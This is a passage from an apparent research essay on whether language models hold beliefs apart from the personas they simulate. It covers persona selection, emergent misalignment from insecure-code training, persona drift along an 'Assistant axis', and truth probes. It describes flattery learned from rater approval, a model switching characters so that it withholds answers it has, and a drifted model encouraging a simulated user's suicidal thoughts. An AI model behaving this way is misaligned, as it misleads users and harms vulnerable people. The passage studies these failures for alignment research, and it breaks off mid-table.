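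A simulator theorist will reply that the actor also has a life outside his roles. He has to eat and manage his money, and how he does so shows what he believes about food and money. A base model has nothing comparable between texts. This difference is real, but it supports the fourth premise, that the network has no beliefs apart from its speakers'. The weak form alone shows only that a model's answer depends on a speaker, and a person's answers may depend on a role and still be her own.

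### Two predictions can disagree

Even if every answer is a prediction of some speaker, the model's own answer can differ from its prediction of the rater, because the two are predictions of different speakers. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the Assistant answering "no" to a question about sugar and 0.97 to the rater answering "yes". Developers can ask the model what it thinks and what the rater would say, and check whether the two answers differ when they should.

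This gives the contrast some meaning, even for someone who accepts the strong form of the objection. A developer may worry that an assistant has become an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the rater's answer in its own turn. That worry makes sense whether or not the Assistant's answer expresses a belief the network holds.

The simulator theorist can accept all this and still say that the developer is comparing two characters, one of which is called "the model" only for convenience. Calling a character "the model" also doesn't prevent it from being badly trained. If post-training rewards agreement with the rater for long enough, the Assistant may become a character who says that sugar makes children hyperactive. The two predictions would then be the same, and the developer would find nothing wrong by comparing them.

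The last section's notation needs a third quantity, B(A = y | o), the probability that the Assistant would say y. Comparing the Assistant with the rater means comparing B(A = y | o) with B(E = y | o). Honesty concerns B(Y = y | o), but a simulator theorist may doubt that the network has any such probability of its own.

### Predicting someone who knows

There is some reason to think that it must have one. Suppose that the speaker is an expert who gives the true answer 95% of the time, whatever the truth turns out to be. To predict her, the network needs some idea of what is true. If p is the probability it gives to sugar having no effect, the probability that she says "no effect" is

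0.95 · p + 0.05 · (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9 · p

If p is 0.95, the network should assign a probability of about 90% to her saying "no effect", but if p is 0.5, its prediction can be no better than a guess. One could even infer p from the prediction. On this account, a prediction of what a well-informed speaker would say contains an estimate of the fact itself, and asking the model to answer as such a speaker is a way to get that estimate.

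Arithmetic is the clearest example, because a network continuing a careful accountant's working has to get the sums right, and knowing that accountants usually do isn't enough. janus makes a related point about text that hardly has a speaker, such as the year in a timestamp. A better model of the world helps a network predict such text, whatever anyone in the text wants or believes.

Andreas gives an example in which a model seems to distinguish the facts from a character's beliefs. Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a GPT-3 model wrote that she predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt described her as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that she predicts the bowling ball will land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. One example doesn't show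 how often a model does this, but it is hard to explain if the model has only a list of what physicists and beginners say.

The simulator theorist replies that the statement that Pat is wrong also comes from a speaker in the text, a narrator of physics stories who knows some physics. More generally, to predict experts, the network needs an estimate of what experts say. This estimate agrees with the truth wherever the experts are right. Where they share a mistake, a good predictor repeats it, and janus insists that a realistic model should do so.

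This reply is weaker for questions that people have already answered in print. The training text contains the experts' verdict on sugar many times over, so a network could learn to predict it without evaluating the evidence from any trial. But the network can't have memorised their verdict on a trial whose results appear for the first time in the prompt. To predict what a competent reviewer would conclude from those results, it has to do something very like drawing the conclusion itself. In such cases, the need to predict informed speakers is a good reason to expect that a network estimates the facts.

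It also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the same estimate for everyone. The network can predict a layman's opinion about sugar from what parents tell each other, without using p. If the Assistant's answers came partly from p and partly from what parents say, p might exist in the network but have little effect on what the Assistant tells the parent.

### Whether a predictor can have beliefs

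People sometimes defend the fourth premise more directly, by arguing that a system that only predicts words can't believe anything. Levinstein and Herrmann examine two versions of this argument. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together word sequences according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. In a 2022 paper, Shanahan accepted that a language model may contain knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does. If someone said that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is, everyone would take it as a figure of speech. On his account, a bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood and only models which words are likely to follow which.

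Levinstein and Herrmann think that both arguments confuse what a system is for with how it works. They compare a language model to an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs beliefs about companies to choose her shares. Decision theory separates an agent's utilities, which represent what it cares about, from its probabilities, which represent what it believes. An agent that doesn't care about truth for its own sake can still do better by keeping track of it. Likewise, a network may track which claims are true because this helps it predict the next word.

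This argument shows only that prediction and belief are compatible. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that language models have beliefs, and they cite work on evolution describing circumstances in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, or in which forming beliefs at all isn't worthwhile. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their own attempts to measure a model's beliefs from its activations went badly, but they blame the methods and don't take the results as evidence that the model has no beliefs.

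A simulator theorist can grant that prediction and belief are compatible and still object to the comparison with an investor. The investor has one portfolio, so she loses money if she believes one thing about a company when buying its shares and the opposite when insuring its factory. A network that predicts an expert in one text and a layman in the next doesn't obviously lose anything by keeping two accounts of sugar, and it would predict less accurately if it made both speakers agree. The usefulness of truth might therefore explain why a network represents facts, but it wouldn't show that the network has a single set of beliefs, as the investor does.

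This leaves the strong form of the objection unproved, because "it only predicts text" doesn't show that the network has no beliefs apart from its speakers'. The investor comparison doesn't refute the strong form either. But the two sides should expect new evidence to have different effects. If the network keeps a separate account for each speaker, evidence about sugar given to one needn't affect the others. If it has one estimate and adapts the wording to the speaker, the evidence should change what every informed speaker says.

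The game of twenty questions is also a poor guide to questions of fact. If the model never chose an object, the network contains no trace of one, but training on texts about sugar shaped its weights before any conversation started. Asked for the capital of France, nearly every speaker would give the same answer, so it hardly matters how the prompt weights the speakers. The strong form is most plausible for matters of taste or opinion, where likely speakers disagree and no fact would lead them to the same answer.

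### What models expect of someone who asserts something

The mixture formula doesn't specify how a speaker's words depend on the speaker's beliefs. If people assert what they believe, a network has to predict what the Assistant believes about sugar in order to predict what it would say about sugar. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to test whether language models connect what a speaker asserts with what the speaker believes.

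"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half conveyed.

Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models, 11 with open weights plus Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences of this kind about 200 everyday matters, such as whether a side gate is closed. The researchers attributed each sentence to a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models found Moore's sentences less sensible than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more sensible than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three kinds in the same order. Rewording the sentences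 made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

The models also distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read the line on her worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when Zheng and colleagues changed a sentence from a plain assertion to one read aloud in the classroom.

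| Sentence | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| Moore's sentence about something not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

On the strong form of the objection, everything a model says is rather like Robin's line from the worksheet, in that the words suit the occasion but nobody vouches for them. An assistant could then tell a parent that sugar has no effect without anyone believing it. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because the models judged Robin's sentences and didn't have to vouch for anything themselves. But it does show that most of them treat the difference between asserting and reciting as important when the speaker is someone else.

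Zheng and colleagues next had the models rate, in 12 situations, how likely Robin was to assert something, deny it, say that she didn't know, or say Moore's sentence. In one situation her evidence and her belief conflict. She might have an engineer's report that a glass skywalk is safe, but be unable to shake the feeling that it will give way. She could say that it is safe if people assert what their evidence supports, but she will say that it isn't if they assert what they believe. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe. Across the 12 situations, the ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what you have good grounds for". Those from the K2 models, with reasoning on, fitted both equally well.

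A model that predicts people will assert what they believe should predict that the sugar rater will keep blaming sugar after reading the trials if they haven't convinced him, and that an Assistant who has been convinced by them will say sugar has no effect. Predicting what an honest and well-informed Assistant would say would therefore involve estimating what the Assistant believes, and through that, estimating the facts.

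But the models didn't apply this consistently. Zheng and colleagues also asked them the reverse question, which situation Robin was probably in when she said Moore's sentence. A listener who reasoned from the models' expectations would consider only situations where the models had expected her to say it. Most of the models also accepted other situations, particularly ones where she disbelieves what her evidence shows. With reasoning on, the models in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations where they had ruled out her saying it.

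The models' written reasoning suggests why. When Moore's sentence came without any context, the models rejected it in 70% of the reasoning passages by citing the paradox or a rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than deriving it from what a speaker may assert. They add that such passages may not reflect the computation behind a judgement. Philosophers have written a great deal about Moore's paradox, so a model can repeat their rule that assertion requires belief even if no belief governs its own assertions.

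## The trained assistant as the speaker whose answer counts

The strong form of the objection holds only if nothing makes any one of the speakers the model itself. An obvious reply is that post-training makes the Assistant the speaker in every chat, so the Assistant's answer is the model's own. The strength of this reply depends partly on how definite and stable a character training produces, and on whether that character has beliefs about sugar or only reproduces what raters liked.

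### How a training example changes the Assistant

Under the persona selection model, a training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give this response to this prompt, and they predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. The strictest version treats training as Bayesian updating: the network has several hypotheses about the speaker, and each example adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it is the easiest to calculate with.

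Suppose a parent says she is sure the birthday cake made her son hyperactive, and a rater rewards the response "Yes, it was the sugar". The table gives three hypotheses about the Assistant, with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis about the Assistant | Weight before | Probability of this response | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid expert | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Flatterer who knows about the trials | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
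| Sincere believer in the sugar theory | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Each new weight is the old weight times the probability of the response, divided by the sum of these products, 0.285. A real training example changes a network far less than this, but thousands of similar examples might together change it as much. The change would also affect answers on topics other than sugar. An Assistant who is probably a flatterer is likely to praise bad poems too, even if no rater rewarded it for that.

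*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an alarming case of this kind of generalisation. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The trained model gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to 50% of a set of test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappears if the prompts in the training examples ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a program unasked is probably malicious, but someone who writes them on request is only following instructions. The code is essentially the same in both cases, so a model that had merely learned to write bad code should have behaved the same way after both kinds of training.

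In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. It had learned a fact about a character and used it to produce the character's words.

The Assistant also has traits that no developer would have chosen. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues think the network builds the Assistant partly out of human characters from its pre-training. They also cite evidence that some directions in the network's activations respond to text in which people are sycophantic or secretive, and that adding these directions during a chat makes the Assistant behave the same way. One comparison of models before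 and after post-training found that under 1% of such directions were new.

This evidence is good enough to justify taking the persona selection model seriously. But it comes from a survey of results that had mostly been published already by others, and Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour counts for or against their account.

### Whether anything stands behind the Assistant

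Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's beliefs and aims explain everything a chatbot does, and they contrast two pictures. In the first, the network is a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. It has its own aims and plays the Assistant to further them. In the second, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside that simulation. The network works out what the Assistant would probably do, and has no aims that could distort the result.

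If there is a shoggoth behind the Assistant, the Assistant's answer about sugar is a performance, and the model's own answer would be whatever the shoggoth believes. But if the network is like an operating system, the parent has no one to ask other than the Assistant.

Text that models produce outside chats is some evidence against the shoggoth. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued with the settings of a programming notebook rather than a poem, as though the request had been one field in a long file. One would expect this of a base model, whereas an actor who had stopped playing the Assistant would presumably do something that suited its own purposes.

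Marks and colleagues also think that training can more easily adapt a character the network has already learned than create a new agent. Nearly every post-training example is a dialogue in which a helpful and knowledgeable person could have given the response, so an adapted character can fit these examples, and training tends to reuse what is already there. They are less confident about the future, because more post-training gives the network more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate about how assistants behave, though they think it could.

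A possibility between these two pictures matters a good deal for the parent question. A network might be able to produce both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to produce an Alice who lies about the Olympics. Or it could produce Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, but the network contains the answer and the user doesn't get it. A mechanism that selects characters like this could be very simple and needn't have beliefs of its own.

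### The coin flip

In a chat, the network normally writes only the Assistant's turns, but it can also continue the user's. Marks and colleagues used this to test whether the Assistant's preferences affect predictions of someone else's words. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the Assistant. The task is to work out the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program that calculates how to poison a city's water supply most harmfully if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result.

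In earlier tests by Anthropic, the dice problem was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program was among its least preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Nothing in the message suggests that the coin is biased, so a good prediction would make the two about equally likely.

Marks and colleagues then made 50 versions by combining five preferred tasks with five that the model disprefers, and putting the preferred task on heads in half of them and on tails in the other half. This rules out a simple liking for the word "heads". They counted only the probabilities of the two outcomes. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50%, while the trained model gave the preferred one a substantially higher probability. (The 88% comes from a single message and the 50% from the base model's results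 across all the versions, so the difference between them isn't a measure of the average effect.)

This result is hard to explain on the strict simulator view, since the Assistant's preferences should then affect only the Assistant's lines and not the user's coin. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, as in the shoggoth picture. It may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant likes. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to all the text the network produces, which could happen even if the network is like an operating system and has no aims.

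A leak of this kind would interfere with the comparison between what the Assistant would say about sugar and what the rater would say. Suppose the correct probability of the rater answering "yes" is 0.97 and the Assistant's is 0.10. If a fifth of the prediction about the rater really comes from the Assistant, the network will give the rater's "yes" a probability of

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.796

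The gap between the two speakers falls from 0.87 to about 0.70. If more of the Assistant's views leaked into the model's predictions of the rater, a developer might conclude that the model answers as the rater would, when it was predicting that the rater would answer like the Assistant. The base model could help detect this, since it has no trained Assistant whose views could leak. If it predicts the rater's mistakes much better than the trained model does, the trained model's predictions of the rater probably contain some of the Assistant's views.

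The coin flip concerns which task the Assistant would rather do, so it doesn't show that opinions about facts leak in the same way. If they did, that would be some evidence that the model has an answer of its own, because a view on sugar that showed up whoever was speaking would look more like the network's opinion than one character's. But it could also be a crude habit, such as a general reluctance to produce text in which sugar is harmful, and that would hardly count as a belief.

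### How firmly the Assistant stays in place

If the Assistant's answer is to count as the model's own, the Assistant should still be present at the end of a long conversation. Researchers can now track this in a model's activations. In 2025, according to Beckmann and Butlin, Runjin Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and took the difference between the activations. The resulting "persona vectors" included directions for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, which the researchers could use to predict and control changes in a model's personality. The Assistant's tendency to agree with the parent may therefore depend on where the model's activations lie along one direction, and that position could change while the Assistant otherwise seemed much the same.

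Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters in three models with published weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses, discarded those that didn't fit the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. Depending on the model, just 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles.

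The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, a model told to answer as itself was only 0.03 from the evaluators' end. Along the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle. So the default speaker has a recognisable place among the characters that a model can produce. Much of this arrangement seems to come from pre-training, because the base version of Gemma had almost identical directions when given the same responses. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the model's ordinary activations and its average activations when playing a role.

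Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant's region. They found that coding, how-to questions and other limited tasks kept the models close to the Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users moved the models away from it, as did pressing the models to reflect on how they work. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis prevented this.

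Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on one of these conversations, in which questions about inner experience gradually lead Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. At the end of the conversation they asked "who are you?" ten times, and each time the model called itself a ghost in the machine. They then took the activations that the model had stored while processing the Assistant's earlier turns and shifted them by about 15% along the Assistant axis in some layers, without changing the text of the conversation. When they asked the question ten more times, the model called itself a language model every time. They also asked both versions 12 other questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 for a normal Assistant to 9 for the conscious-seeming character. The shift lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

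So the model's persona depends partly on its stored activations and not only on the transcript. This experiment covered one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. In their other experiment, the model's position on the Assistant axis while it read the user's messages was nearly the same whether or not they had held the Assistant in place during its own turns. They suggest that the network uses this direction to represent the user while the user is speaking. If so, anyone who looks for the model's own view in its activations during the user's messages may be measuring the user instead.

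A question about what to serve at a birthday party keeps a model near the Assistant character. But a parent who distrusts the first answer may ask what the model *really* thinks, whether it was trained to say that, and what it would say if it were free. These questions push the model to reflect on its own workings, which Lu and colleagues found to be one cause of drift away from the Assistant. Pressing harder for the model's own answer therefore makes it more likely that a different character will reply.

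But a model's character could drift without its opinion on sugar changing. It could come to describe itself as a ghost, for example, and still report the trials correctly. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and style of a response.

### Who holds the belief

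In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes realising a persona from pretending to be one. Someone pretending to be a villain keeps her own values and sets them aside for the performance. If a system realises a persona, the persona's values and beliefs govern what the system does. The first reply works only if the model realises the Assistant, since an answer the model only pretended to believe would hardly be its own.

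Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which the Assistant, asked to play Voldemort, still refused harmful requests. When researchers induced the character more deeply, the model complied. In the first case the Assistant is playing Voldemort, and in the second Voldemort seems to have replaced the Assistant. By this standard, post-trained models mostly realise the Assistant, because they keep the Assistant's values when they play someone else.

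Chalmers writes of "quasi-beliefs", which play the part of beliefs in making sense of a system's behaviour, whether or not they are real beliefs. This lets him avoid claiming that models literally believe things. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical essay, objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. The essay argues that one eventually has to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. The parent can leave much of this unsettled for now, because a quasi-belief about sugar would give her nearly everything she wants from a belief if it made the Assistant give everyone the same answer and revise it after a new trial.

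Identifying what has the quasi-belief is harder. Chalmers rejects the model in the abstract, partly because it behaves so differently across contexts. He also rejects the hardware, since several data centres may handle successive messages in one chat, and one chip may serve many chats at once. He settles on the thread, which is the conversation together with whatever runs it. On this view, if a company's system switches the chat to another model halfway through, the parent is still talking to the same thread.

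The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same facts about data centres. He argues that each step of a conversation is a separate event, connected to the others only by the written record, and that the lasting companion the user perceives is an illusion.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the conversation, which the user and one or more models sustain together, and that Birch is looking for it in the wrong place. They rely on the interpretivist idea that something has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is the best way to predict what it does. They compare the Assistant to a Ruthless Queen whom someone plays in Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict the Queen's behaviour at least as well from the player's beliefs and desires as from her own. The player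 also explains what happens when the game breaks off, so the Queen isn't an additional mind. They argue that the Assistant has no such player, because several models may produce its words and those models show no coherent psychology of their own outside chats. Keeling and Street cite as evidence the kind of text that Claude produced when asked for a poem without chat formatting. They conclude that the best predictions come from ascribing beliefs to the Assistant itself.

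The user's part in sustaining the character creates a problem for the parent. If her certainty about the cake helps to shape the Assistant's character in this chat, an Assistant that agrees with her may be a real character with a real belief. Keeling and Street can reply that post-training and the developer's instructions also shape the character, usually much more than one user's opinion does. But they don't treat the Assistant that answers a neutral question as more genuine than the one that answers her.

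Beckmann and Butlin reject Birch's view for a different reason. When Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before it began the next line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The network stores such features and uses them at later steps, so the steps share far more than a transcript. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token at position 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would read the same two words but have to form its own plan, and might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin make the same argument against Chalmers's thread, and prefer what they call the virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation.

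They then add two alternatives to the instance view. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only as long as one persona does within a conversation. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a given persona, wherever the model is running. The best argument for the instance view is that after a change of persona, the network still has access to everything it stored under the old one. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain, likewise kept his memories and was still Gage. The persona views have the advantage that a persona's beliefs and values fit together, while an instance's may not after a drastic change of persona.

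Suppose the Assistant tells the parent that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive. Forty messages later, after much talk about its inner life, the model calls itself a ghost in the machine and says that it does. The accounts disagree about whose answers these are.

| Account | What could hold the belief | Whose answers these are |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | At most, a single step of computation | No lasting speaker's |
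| Chalmers | The thread, even if the model changes | The same thread's, before and after a change of view |
| Keeling and Street | The character in this conversation | One character's if the change was gradual, perhaps two characters' if it was sudden |
| Beckmann and Butlin, instance | One model in one conversation | The same instance's, before and after a change of view |
| Beckmann and Butlin, instance-persona | One persona in one conversation | Two different minds' |
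| Beckmann and Butlin, model-persona | One persona in all of a model's conversations | The Assistant's and the ghost's, each of which also speaks in other chats |

People who ask what "the model" thinks about sugar usually want an answer that holds beyond one chat. Only the model-persona view gives them a single believer whose answer could do so. On this view, if two users tell the Assistant incompatible things about recent events, the same mind will believe one thing in one chat and the opposite in the other. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The view also requires personas to have boundaries clear enough that one can recognise the same persona in another chat. Beckmann and Butlin have partial evidence for three such personas (the Assistant, an "evil" one and the conscious-seeming one), but they don't claim to have settled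 which view is right.

On any of the other accounts, a developer who asks the question in a thousand chats is surveying a thousand believers or none. This may matter less than it seems if the believers are Assistants who have been told nothing relevant. The chats share one set of weights, so these Assistants should nearly all agree. The survey then shows what a new Assistant will believe, which is most of what the developer wanted to know.

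### An Assistant made from approval

The hardest objection to treating the Assistant's answer as the model's own is that raters helped to make the Assistant. Suppose they rewarded the sugar theory so often that training selected the sincere believer from the table of three hypotheses. This Assistant tells every parent the same thing and has no hidden opinion, so it isn't flattering anyone. But its sincere answer is exactly the one the rater would give, so its own answer may already be an evaluator prediction.

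One reply is that the cause of a belief doesn't determine what the belief is about. If a girl learned from her teacher's marks that sugar makes children hyperactive, her belief is about sugar, and she may keep it long after forgetting the teacher. The sincere believer's belief is also about sugar, since a large new trial should make it reconsider and news about the rater should not. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the believer is honest but not truthful, like the referee with false suspicions about his linesmen.

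 This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it saves only the word "own". The parent still hears the rater's mistake.

The persona selection model helps her a little more. Raters see a tiny fraction of the questions that people ask, and a character comes with beliefs that the network learned in pre-training. If raters' approval mostly selects a candid expert, most of the expert's opinions will come from pre-training rather than from raters. But flattery generalises just as well as candour. Raters who disagree with one another could even encourage it. If half of them blame sugar and half don't, a character who blames sugar and an expert who doesn't will each please half, while a flatterer who can tell from the prompt what a rater thinks will please them all. Developers might reduce the problem by adapting the remedy for insecure code. If the prompts in training examples that reward agreement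 openly asked for it, agreeing would be weaker evidence that the Assistant is a flatterer.

None of this deals with a network that switches characters, as in the case of Alice and Bob. Training on approval might teach it to produce a paediatrician for the sceptical parent and a sincere believer for the parent who blames the cake. Each character would say what it believes, so checking the speaker for insincerity would find nothing. The network would be using its prediction of the evaluator to choose the speaker. The switch might not show up as drift either, because a paediatrician and a well-meaning nutrition adviser who blames sugar could both be close to the helpful end of the Assistant axis. A developer could catch the switch by asking the model the same question as different parents, but this wouldn't show which answer, if either, agrees with the network's own estimate of what sugar does.

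## Looking for the model's belief in its internal activations

Researchers could look in the activations for the network's own estimate of what sugar does. If a network marks the claim about sugar as false whether an expert, a layman or the Assistant is speaking, it has a belief apart from its speakers', and the fourth premise of the strong objection is wrong. To make this second reply to the simulator view, researchers need a way to read the mark and some reason to think that it represents what is true rather than what a speaker believes, since a network that models many speakers probably represents their beliefs too.

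### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers start with statements that everyone agrees are true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and label them accordingly. They run each statement through the network and record the activations for its last token at one layer. They use the last token because a token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's can reflect the whole statement. The researchers then fit a classifier, the probe, to predict the label from these activations alone, without changing the network's weights.

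The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here φ is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations (real networks have thousands), and that training has set the weights to 1.5 and −1 and the constant to 0. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (2, 1), the sum is 2 and the probe outputs 0.88. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (−1, 0.5), the sum is −2 and the probe outputs 0.12. A developer can then test the claim "Sugar makes children hyperactive". If its activations are (−0.4, 1), the sum is −1.6 and the probe outputs 0.17, so the developer concludes that the network represents the claim as probably false. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations,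 which researchers call a truth direction.

The figure of 0.17 may not be the network's degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with a story about a man who forecasts share prices by listening to his uncle. The uncle is always wrong, so the nephew predicts the opposite of whatever he says. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle buys shares according to his own views. A probe is like the nephew. It is trained to match the labels, so it will use anything in the activations that helps, whether or not the network uses that information as a belief.

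To find out whether probes work on new subjects, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained them in 2023 on statements about five subjects, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b and an extra set of statements about capitals. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. The highest scores were for the capitals, which overlapped with another subject in the training set. So far, the probes seem to have found a general representation of truth.

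Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on ordinary statements got only 37% to 41% of the negated science facts right, when guessing would get about half. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes had some sensitivity to negation, but too little to beat guessing. They then trained new probes on the ordinary versions of the same science facts, together with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated science facts was still only 53% to 60%.

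Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but they expect a related problem to remain, because researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label confidently. For those statements, truth usually coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online, accepted by scientists, or believed by a particular person. If the sugar rater is right about capitals, animals and the elements, a probe trained on those subjects could have found a direction for what he believes. It would then classify the claim about sugar as true.

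### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. For each question they write one text that answers "yes", x⁺ ("Does sugar make children hyperactive? Yes"), and one that answers "no", x⁻. They record the network's activations for both texts and train a linear probe to estimate from each set the probability that the text is true.

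Every x⁺ ends in "yes" and every x⁻ in "no", so a probe could easily learn to tell the two words apart and nothing else. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. They then adjust the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

- consistency: (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²
- confidence: min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

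The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe to output 0.5 for everything, and the confidence penalty discourages this. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". The penalties are

(0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and min(0.9, 0.2)² = 0.04

for a total of 0.05. A probe that answers 0.5 both times has a consistency penalty of 0 but a confidence penalty of 0.25, so it does worse.

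The method sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups and kept the better one. They also describe how one could, in principle, tell which group is true by using sentences joined by "and".

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for favouring one word over the other, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The most interesting result for the second reply comes from a model called UnifiedQA. When a series of wrongly answered questions came before the real one, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to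 83.8%. The bad examples seem to have changed the model's answers without removing the correct ones from its activations. However, most of the other models weren't misled by the bad examples, so the evidence for a gap between answers and activations came mainly from UnifiedQA.

Two features of the method make it difficult to identify the model's own belief. First, the confidence penalty pushes a probe towards extreme values. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its penalty by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead, even if the network is unsure. Contrast-consistent search could therefore find at most what the network believes, not how strongly it believes it.

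Second, a person's opinions are usually consistent too. If the rater thinks "yes" is correct, he thinks "no" is wrong. Using the earlier probabilities, suppose one probe reads off the network's estimate of what sugar does and another reads off its prediction of the rater's verdict.

| What the probe reads off | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of sugar | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 |
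| The rater's verdict | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 |

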